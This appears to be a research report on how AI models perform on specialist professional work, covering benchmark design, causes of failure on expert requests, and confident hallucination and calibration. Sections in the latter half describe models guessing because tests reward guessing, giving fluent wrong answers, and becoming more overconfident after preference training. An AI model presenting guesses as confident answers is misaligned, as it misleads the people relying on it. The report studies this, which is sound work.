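The decline seems steep but gradual. Partial-credit scores fall by similar amounts between the three tiers, 29 and 25 points, although no system passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier. These comparisons are limited because the tiers don't follow a difficulty scale fixed in advance. Sun and colleagues describe the easiest tier as work that current agents can partly complete and the hardest as work on which most agents score zero. They chose the middle tier for breadth, with at least one task from every field.

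XpertBench, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, has 1,346 tasks in more than 80 categories, including finance, law and healthcare. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned about 66% of the weighted rubric points on a sample of 245 tasks, which *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a "pronounced performance ceiling". The best scores by field were 84.65% in finance, 65.54% in law and 49.58% in engineering and applied science. All the models tested are now out of date.

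XpertBench has no tier of routine questions, so the ceiling on its scores doesn't show how far or how quickly performance drops between routine and expert work. The researchers asked experts for tasks that models would probably fail, then kept the ones that current models did poorly on.

### How a test can create a cliff

A test that selects its hard questions because models failed them will always show a drop in scores on those questions. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 equally hard questions. It will get about 300 wrong. If the tester labels those 300 "hard", the model's score is 0% on the hard questions and 100% on the rest. If the tester runs the model again, it will score about 70% on both groups.

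Hard subsets such as PRBench's do contain harder questions, so part of the drop would remain in a second run. Some of it would also appear in models that weren't used to select the questions, because models tend to share weaknesses. To measure the real drop, a tester has to define difficulty without looking at which questions the models failed. UNDERWRITE comes closer to this by rating how surprising each correct answer was.

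The other artefact comes from all-or-nothing grading. Small errors accumulate across the parts of a task, as they did across the rules of an insurance claim, and this can also make a gentle decline look steep. Suppose every task has 20 independent requirements, and a model becomes slightly less reliable on each requirement as the work gets harder:

| Difficulty tier | Requirements met | Tasks with all 20 met |
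|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 82% |
| 2 | 97% | 54% |
| 3 | 95% | 36% |
| 4 | 93% | 23% |
| 5 | 91% | 15% |

The model's reliability on each requirement falls by only two percentage points per tier, but its pass rate drops from 82% to 54% between the first tier and the second. A client who needs all 20 requirements met will be let down far more often in the second tier. However, a firm that tracked individual requirements would see a steady decline, which it could project to harder work.

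Partial-credit scores in Agents' Last Exam also fall, so all-or-nothing grading can't explain the whole decline. But these scores can hide partial success, because many tasks give zero if the agent fails to meet a hard requirement. One such task required the agent to transcribe an orchestral recording and submit printed sheet music, a music file and a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, produced the music file but apparently not the other two, so it got zero before its notes were compared with the recording.

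### The case for a gradual decline

The strongest evidence for a gradual decline comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", success drops steeply as tasks get longer, so a modest improvement in the models takes them from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. In a "rising tide", success depends much less on length, and improvements in the models raise success on short and long tasks together.

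The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept those on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 wrote short examples of each task that included all the necessary information. Then 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, all since superseded, answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers per example from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient and a manager could use it without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that.

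The first version of the study, from spring 2026, covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, while the July version has 60,845 ratings. The table gives approximate success rates calculated from the July version's fitted curves, which pool all 41 models.

| Time a person would need | Minimally sufficient | At least average quality | Superior quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 59% | 34% |
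| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 46% | 25% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 40% | 21% |

None of the columns shows an abrupt drop. The share of minimally sufficient answers falls by only 19 percentage points between 6-minute tasks and 100-hour tasks, which are 1,000 times as long.

The best models of each period also improved at a similar pace on short and long tasks. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of answers that were at least minimally sufficient rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. For tasks of three to four hours, Mertens and colleagues had estimated in the first version of their paper that success rose from about 50% to 65% over the same period.

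METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had found a much steeper decline in 2025, mostly on software tasks. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, METR's curve implies a success rate of about 34% on tasks ten times as long, while the rising-tide curve implies 53%. But even METR's curve drops by only about 8 points when a task doubles in length, so the decline is gradual in both studies.

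Mertens and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope of its curve. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but they would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that METR used tasks with fairly definite right answers, such as finding a bug, while most office work can be done acceptably in many ways. If so, METR's steeper curve may be the better guide to expert-level requests that have a definite right answer, such as whether a policy's waiting period applies to a claim.

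### What the gradual average can hide

The study's main measure, minimally sufficient work, is a low standard for a coverage decision or a treatment plan. Models met it 60% of the time, but did work of superior quality only 27% of the time. Raising the standard a little also greatly shortens the tasks a model can manage. In the first version of the study, the best models of mid-2024 had a 50% chance of producing minimally sufficient work on a three-hour task. For work of average quality, they had the same chance only on tasks of about nine minutes. The difference is so large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a drop of about 10 percentage points corresponds to a huge difference in task length.

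The ratings also record only whether an answer seemed acceptable, and there was no answer key to check it against. Some of the successes in the table are therefore probably confident failures. If these are more common in difficult work, the true decline is steeper than the measured one, but the study gives no way to estimate by how much.

The length of a task is also a poor measure of how specialised it is. An experienced adjuster might settle the question about the burst pipe and the flooded river in 20 minutes, while a routine inventory of the damaged furniture could take all day. A model could therefore do well on long tasks and still fail on short ones that depend on an unusual rule.

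Averaging can also make abrupt declines look gradual. A model might always succeed at each of ten kinds of work up to a certain length and always fail beyond it. If those ten lengths are evenly spaced, the average success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, from 100% to 90% to 80% and so on.

Mertens and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting separate curves for each model and each of 22 groups of occupations. No group had a slope close to METR's. Success rates hardly changed with task length in healthcare practitioners' work, and fell by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length in business and financial operations. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any group, 49.8%, with no clear relationship between success and task length. With only 600 legal ratings, the data are consistent with anything from a slightly steeper decline than average to an improvement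 on longer tasks.

These groups are still broad. The business and financial operations group includes insurance underwriters, claims adjusters, accountants and event planners. If models failed abruptly on one insurer's flood claims, the group's curve would not show it.

The evidence supports a gradual decline across office work as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether the decline within a single specialism is abrupt or gradual. To settle that, experts would need to design a test that makes one kind of case harder in small steps, without looking at how models perform.

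### How fast the boundary moves

Whether the decline is abrupt or gradual, the boundary of what models can do is moving quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name. The other models in the company's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, so about half of the year's rise came from a single model.

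On this test, progress looks much more like a crashing wave. But grading affects how sudden progress looks, just as it affects how sudden a decline looks across difficulty tiers. If each project had 20 independent requirements, an agent that improved from meeting 83% of them to meeting 96% would go from completing about 2% of projects to completing about 44%, which is close to the actual rise. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore produce this jump, although it would still seem sudden to a business that buys finished projects.

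Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen quickly too. In June, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the 152 public tasks. By mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol, which has also been superseded, had passed 30.6% of them, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, passing 45.9% of tasks with a partial-credit score of 77.4%.

Some of that increase comes from changes to the tasks. The current version has 122 public tasks, and models tested on both versions tend to score higher on this one. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of them, compared with 38.2% of the 147 tasks on the archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. GPT-6 Astra rose from 34.2% to 42.6%. The current leaderboard doesn't separate the tiers, so it can't show whether agents have begun to pass the tasks that nearly all of them failed in June.

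GDPval is less useful for locating the boundary. OpenAI designed it to compare models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, but recent scores mostly come from GDPval-AA, a variant run by Artificial Analysis. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, an article by the vendor Labellerr that relays Anthropic's figures, lists ratings of 1932 for Fable 5, 1890 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1769 for GPT-5.5. Newer models have replaced all three. If the ratings work like those in chess, a 42-point lead means Fable 5's work would beat Opus 4.8's about 56% of the time. That win rate doesn't measure whether either model's work was good enough to send to a client.

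Test makers also keep raising the difficulty as models improve. The top score on Snorkel AI's newer finance test, SnorkelFinance 2.0, is 25.1%. Models can therefore improve quickly and still score low on a new test, and a firm that reads only the latest headlines could conclude that they have not improved in years.

### What this means for a firm with year-old tests

A firm that last tested its AI system in December 2025 has no results for the models that now lead these rankings. How outdated its results are depends on the work. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate on ordinary office tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, if a model failed 30% of a firm's test cases a year ago, its successor would fail about 22 or 23% of them, and the firm might need only small changes to its rules about which cases go to a person. On freelance projects, the best agent's failure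 rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in about a year. A firm with similar work could be paying people to do a lot of work that an agent can now do.

Old test results can also make a system look safer than it is, because a new model can be better overall but worse at a particular firm's work. GPT-5 scored 58.70% overall on XpertBench, and GPT-5.4 scored 64.78%. The finance score rose by 20 points, but the score for engineering and applied science fell from 48.20% to 42.84%. The sample is small enough that the fall could be chance. Still, an engineering firm that upgraded because of the overall score and kept relying on its old test results would not have known whether the new model was worse at its work.

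The boundary is also unlikely to disappear soon. Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends continue, the best models will do minimally sufficient work on 88 to 97% of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. They project work of at least average quality on 85 to 96% of the tasks. Even at 96%, a firm that used the models for 1,000 such tasks without review would send out about 40 pieces of work below an average worker's standard.

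## Why do specialist requests defeat models that handle routine ones?

How much a better model will help a firm depends on why its current one fails. These failures have at least six likely causes, which need different remedies. Only one, the need for rare knowledge, has strong experimental support. Researchers have mostly inferred the others from the mistakes models make.

A question about a deductible avoids all six. Countless documents explain deductibles, insurers use the term in much the same way, the answer takes one subtraction, and the customer supplies the numbers. The claim for the house with the burst pipe and the flooded river could go wrong in any of six ways. The model might:

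- not recall how the state's courts treat anti-concurrent cause clauses
- assume the usual policy wording instead of reading this policy's
- find the exception for pipe leaks but fail to apply it to the exclusion
- not notice that two sources of water are involved
- not ask which water reached which room
- rely on a decision that a later court overturned

The table shows how far four common remedies help. "Untested" means there is no direct evidence.

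| Cause | Evidence for the cause | Relevant documents | Domain training | Longer reasoning | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare knowledge | Experiments | Help | Probably helps | Helps | Helps |
| Industry habits | Error patterns | Help partly | Untested | Untested | Seems to help |
| Multi-step procedures | Error patterns, small pilot | Help partly | Helps a little | May help | Unclear |
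| Unnamed problems | Error patterns | Not enough | Untested | No sign of help | Helps partly |
| Missing facts | Very little | Help if the fact is on file | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Changed rules | Follows from how training works | Help | Helps until the next change | Doesn't help | Helps only if trained later |

### Rare knowledge

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when more documents mentioned both, and the paper found that the link was causal. It estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few documents cover. Giving the models relevant documents reduced the problem.

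Large models now store most of the rare facts that researchers have tested, but they often fail to recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and asking for the rest, and whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts.

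Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. When it had to answer immediately, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-read pages. Letting it reason first raised recall by about 11 points for the most-read pages and about 20 points for the least-read, which narrowed the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

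The direction of a question also affects recall. A model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when questions followed the direction in which Wikipedia presented them and 74% when they reversed it. Reverse questions were no harder when the model had multiple-choice options.

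Experts often have to work in the harder direction. A lawyer usually starts with a client's facts and needs to find the right case. If this finding carries over to law, a model could summarise a decision correctly when given its name but fail to mention it when it is relevant to a client's problem.

Training data probably covers even an obscure Wikipedia page better than most trial court rulings, so models may store less of what specialists need. They can't have stored an insurer's private manual unless someone trained them on it. Training on a specialist field probably helps with published knowledge, as it did for INS-S1 on China's actuarial exam.

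Search can supply what a model doesn't recall, but only if the model uses it well. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked how finance agents found the web pages they tried to open. In 26.7% of cases, Claude Fable 5, since superseded, went to a site that had not appeared in its earlier searches. Most of the other models did this less than 5% of the time. Addresses that models produced from memory failed more often than those found by searching, because the page didn't exist or the site blocked access. Search can also distract a model, which may be why it lowered some scores on PRBench.

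### Industry habits and local rules

When a firm's practice differs from the industry's, the industry's version will appear far more often in a model's training data. The model may give the common answer even when it has access to the firm's rule, as the agents tested in UNDERWRITE did when they recommended products the insurer didn't sell.

Investment methods cause similar confusion. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can describe and apply the decision procedures of nine well-known investors. Benjamin Graham and Warren Buffett both looked for a "margin of safety", meaning a price well below what a company is worth. Graham mechanically compared the price with the company's net assets, whereas Buffett estimates the cash the business will earn. A model that uses Buffett's method to answer a question about Graham describes a sensible way to invest but gets the answer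 wrong.

A second model checked how often answers blurred distinct rules in this way. It flagged 3.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.1% of GPT-5.5's. A different, stricter judge flagged 96.3% of the answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model, so the true gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Newer models have replaced all three. In UNDERWRITE, too, the most accurate models rarely recommended the wrong products, so using a stronger model seems to help.

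These error patterns don't prove that industry habits caused the mistakes. A better test would give a model two versions of the same manual, identical except that one has the standard rule and the other has an unusual rule.

In Ant Group's work on underwriting, accuracy rose sharply when researchers added experts' unwritten rules to the model's instructions. This suggests that much of the problem was missing rules, which is easy to fix. But the model still got about one case in five wrong. More training on general insurance material might not fix these remaining errors, and could even strengthen the habit behind them. Training on the firm's own decisions seems more promising.

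### Knowing a procedure and applying it

Many expert decisions follow a sequence in which one step can end the process. Buffett first asks whether he understands the business, and Chen and Qu note that he has said he doesn't understand drug companies. A model applying his method to a drug company should therefore reject the company at once. If it goes on to analyse the share price, it has failed to apply the method, even if the analysis is good.

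Chen and Qu gave each answer two scores, both from 0 to 1. The step score measures whether the answer names each step, reaches the right verdict on it and cites the facts needed to support that verdict. The overall score covers the steps as well as things such as citing the right source and capturing the investor's way of thinking.

| Model | Overall, describing a procedure | Overall, applying it | Steps, describing a procedure | Steps, applying it |
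|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Claude's overall score was slightly higher for applying procedures than for describing them, but its step score was 20 points lower. A firm that graded only overall quality would have missed this weakness. The cheapest of the three models did as well on the steps as the other two, so a stronger model may not help much. But the step scores for applying procedures come from only 12 questions. The models also worked from memory, so poor recall may explain some of the failures.

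A pilot tested two cheap models on ten questions to separate recall from application. The models scored 0.65 and 0.69 from memory, 0.81 and 0.84 with three relevant extracts, and 0.73 and 0.72 with the full source on which the expected answer was based. Chen and Qu treat the last result's shortfall from a perfect score, about 0.28, as the gap that remains even with complete information. But the models did better with the extracts, so part of that shortfall must come from how they received the information. If this holds up in a larger test, an insurer would do better to give a model the relevant clauses than the whole manual.

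The evidence Chen and Qu cite doesn't support their further claim that, in finance, medicine and law alike, models do 15 to 30 points worse at following expert procedures than at recalling facts.

In finance, the 16-point drop came from a 20-question pilot on older models, and they acknowledge that it disappeared in the main test. In medicine, they cite a 20-point gap between single-step and multi-step questions in MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, doesn't report accuracy for the two types separately. In a sample of its American questions, 98% were multi-step, leaving very few single-step questions for comparison. In law, they say that GPT-4 did 15 to 25 points worse at applying rules than at recalling them on LegalBench. It actually scored about 59% on recall and 82% on application, although the tasks were different.

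Multi-step work may still be harder, as the French medical exam questions suggest, but the gap there was only about 5 points.

Jin and colleagues show why searching is harder when a question takes several steps. One question describes a mother with diabetes at length, then asks why her newborn is having seizures. The search program returned passages about managing the mother's diabetes and none that explained the baby's condition. Doctors judged that the textbooks it searched contained enough evidence to answer 88% of a sample of American questions, but the program's top 25 passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 24%. This was a simple program from 2020, and a current agent can work out the first step and then search again.

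Reasoning through each step explicitly may also help. It raised scores by 8 to 14 points in Chen and Qu's tests, but on only three questions. Domain training helped INS-S1 less with claims and underwriting reasoning than with the actuarial exam. Even if a model understands every step, small errors accumulate over a long procedure.

### Problems that nobody names

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models can work out what kind of problem they face without being told. In one of its 223 tasks, the model is asked to write a performance improvement plan for a difficult senior engineer. The file mentions that he sued a former employer and that he alone runs three critical systems.

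Every leading model wrote an ordinary coaching plan for the engineer and scored zero. An experienced manager would realise that the plan could become evidence in a lawsuit. The manager would set goals that the engineer can meet without colleagues' help and that anyone can verify, and would require him to document the systems.

The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks, and all of the top eight failed the same 110 tasks. Newer models have since replaced the leaders. Judging by the paper's totals, at least one of the top eight passed 67% of the financial analysis tasks, but only 25% of the tasks in which another party was working against the user. When Opus failed a task, it still met about 60% of the criteria for a thorough answer, so its failures could look like careful work.

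These scores don't prove that models fail because they misread the problem. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every essential criterion, and there are usually five. A model with an independent 77.5% chance of meeting each of five criteria would pass 28% of the tasks. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* reports that Opus missed exactly one essential criterion on 55 of the 158 tasks it failed.

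Maloo says that models can explain the relevant ideas when asked directly. Rerunning the tasks with a hint would show whether models fail because they don't recognise the problem, but Maloo didn't do this. No human experts attempted the tasks, so nobody knows how many would pass.

Supplying documents isn't enough to solve this, because the models already had the facts they needed. There is also no sign that longer reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 passed 21.1% of the tasks at its normal setting and 12.8% at the longer-reasoning "xHigh" setting. The average scores differed by 8 points, more than the 1 to 3 points that typically separate a model's best and worst runs.

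Using several models looks more promising. Opus and GPT-5.4 passed 82 tasks between them, but both passed only 26 of those. A system that always chose the right model from the top eight would pass 50.7% of the tasks. But Maloo didn't build one, and it would need a way to tell which answer was right. Some of the differences between models may also be due to luck, and the paper doesn't report whether each model passed the same tasks every time.

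A firm could instruct the model to check for problems the firm already knows about, such as someone involved who might sue or who would profit from the advice they are giving. Those instructions wouldn't help with a problem nobody had thought of.

### Facts missing from the request

Experts often begin by asking questions, and a model that answers immediately may have to guess the missing facts. There is little evidence on how often this causes errors, partly because the medical tests were meant to include all the necessary facts. UNDERWRITE's agents have to ask for facts, but they can also fail for many other reasons, so their scores don't show how many errors come from failing to ask.

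One KWBench task comes close to testing whether models ask for facts they lack. The documents from a company up for sale are suspiciously flawless, and no model asked what the seller might have left out. But it isn't a full test, because the benchmark always supplies the facts needed to understand the situation.

Giving the model documents helps only if they contain the missing fact. An adjuster's photographs might show where the water in the kitchen came from, but a policy manual can't. Longer reasoning could help a model realise that it needs this fact, but can't supply it. The simplest remedy is a form that collects the essential facts for each type of claim before the model answers. The form will miss unusual facts that its designers didn't foresee, which are more likely to matter in specialist cases.

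### Rules that have changed

A model's training data can't include a rule published after the data was collected. Longer reasoning won't reveal the new rule, and a stronger model will help only if its training data is more recent.

A model can also keep giving an older rule after the new one enters its training data, because more documents describe the old one. A similar imbalance may explain why several models dated Buffett's idea of "owner earnings" to 1990 instead of 1986. Chen and Qu suggest that the later year appears alongside the idea more often. The models had probably seen both dates, though, so this error doesn't show how they handle a change in the law.

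Outdated information seems to be a fairly small problem so far, judging by Saturn's study of financial advice and Vals AI's legal research test, where agents could search.

Finding a rule through search doesn't establish which version applies. Someone correcting a 2024 tax return needs the rules for 2024, so a system that finds only the latest guidance could give the wrong answer even though its source is genuine and current.

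## Why do wrong answers sound as confident as right ones?

A language model's training text contains far more examples of professional writing than of any particular fact, so the model still writes fluently when it lacks the facts. Standard tests have also encouraged developers to build models that guess. The newest models decline to answer much more often, and most models can roughly estimate how likely they are to be wrong. But these estimates tend to be too low on hard questions, and readers often don't see them.

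### How training produces fluent guesses

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. Models learn spelling, grammar and tone almost perfectly because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. A birthday mentioned in a single obituary follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't stored it can only produce a plausible date.

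"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, in a simplified setting, a model's hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

Similarly, the style of coverage letters appears in many documents, while a state court's interpretation of one exclusion may appear in a single ruling. A model can therefore write a letter in the right style that gets the law wrong.

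In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that others remain because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores nothing, so even an unlikely guess raises a model's expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave little.

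The results of two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show this effect. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

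Some tests of professional work create the same incentive. In Vals AI's legal research test, a model scores zero whether it invents an answer or states that it can't settle the question.

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises test scores, but they didn't train the same model under two scoring systems and compare the results, so we can't tell from their work how much of today's overconfidence comes from such tests.

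### Putting a price on wrong answers

A penalty for errors removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the tester sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

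$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 need penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 with a penalty of 1, 0.2 with a penalty of 3 and −1.0 with a penalty of 9.

Some school exams have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and decline to answer when it is large. They want the main benchmarks to include these penalties, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. They also reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

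They acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and declined leaves out tentative answers such as "I would guess". Omissions are a further problem in professional work, and the penalty deters them only if the grader counts incomplete answers as wrong.

### Scores when errors cost points

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a penalty of 1. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields, each with one short, exact answer. Models can't search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The score is

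$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

so a model that declined everything would score 0. In November 2025, only three of 36 models beat that. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions a model didn't get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partly right answer. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies to the other 61% of questions, so GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly.

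Scores have since risen a great deal. The table combines the 2025 results with those from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026. The shares of wrong and unanswered questions are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores and rates.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
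| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1, since superseded, answered the most questions correctly of any model, but it gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. A firm that passes unanswered questions to a person would be safer with Carbon, even though Carbon answered fewer correctly. The new version of the test drops questions that had become too easy, so the scores understate how much models have improved.

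These are questions about single facts. A model that declines to guess an unfamiliar date may still write a confident treatment plan that leaves out a step.

### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Models respond weakly and inconsistently when a prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

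Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 and found that it made almost no difference. The ten models they tested, now outdated, kept answering expert-level academic questions even when the penalty was ruinous. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, withholding any answer whose stated confidence fell below it. On a scale where declining every question scores 0, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models still scored below zero because they were wrong too often even when they stated high confidence.

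The wording of the prompt can affect how often a model abstains much more than the threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A firm whose system abstains more after such an instruction might wrongly conclude that the system is weighing the risk of each answer.

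Other results are more encouraging. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters had about 40% higher odds of abstaining when the threshold rose by 10 points, and about 40% lower odds when its own confidence rose by the same amount.

Training models to follow confidence thresholds may work better than instructing them to. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the user's risk tolerance in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also trains models to adjust to a stated target, and reports that an earlier attempt produced the same behaviour whatever the target. Moon trained one small model on four thresholds. It answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still too often broke the rule it had been trained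 on.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a tester asks for a confidence level with every answer, groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

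Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 54 right, then gives 40 answers at 70% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps are 5 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 points.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded. In one test, LifeEval, the model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses the age at which they will die. It then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The real probability comes from American government life tables. LifeEval is unusually well suited to studying difficulty because narrowing the range makes the question harder without changing anything else.

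| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All question sets | 88% | 79% | 9 points too high |
| LifeEval, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points too high |
| LifeEval, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 11.5 points too low |

The models' confidence fell as the questions got harder, but their accuracy fell much further. People show the same pattern. Confidence matched accuracy far more closely in models that reason before answering. On LifeEval, these models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the others averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy.

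A low calibration error can hide this problem, because the formula groups answers by confidence regardless of what the questions were about. A system that is equally confident about routine and expert-level requests can therefore have a calibration error of zero while getting most of the expert-level ones wrong. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives every subject equal weight so that easy subjects don't dominate the average and mask poor calibration in the hard ones.

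A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

A model's confidence can still help rank its answers when the percentages are wrong. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on general knowledge, academic subjects and medical entrance exams. Accuracy fell as the subjects became more specialised, but the models remained about as good at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

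A firm could therefore use confidence to sort specialist cases, as long as it set the threshold using specialist cases. Moon set a threshold using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another. At 0.75, it did worse than giving the model the option to abstain.

### What later training does to confidence

After learning to predict text, a model is trained further to be a useful assistant. This includes preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this further training. In the normal chat format, the trained versions averaged 73% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, up from 68%. But their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 6 points to 22.

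That comparison covers several kinds of training at once. Moon studied preference training alone, in four families of small models, and found that it raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 points. One possible reason is that the models that score answers during this training often give higher scores to confident answers, correct or not, according to earlier research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

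Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the leading commercial models, because developers don't release the versions from before this training. The evidence therefore suggests that the training has a harmful effect on open models, but doesn't establish that it has one on the models most firms buy.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observed that the training does reduce hallucinations but worsens calibration. A trained model may be wrong less often, but its confidence may be a less reliable guide to which answers are wrong.

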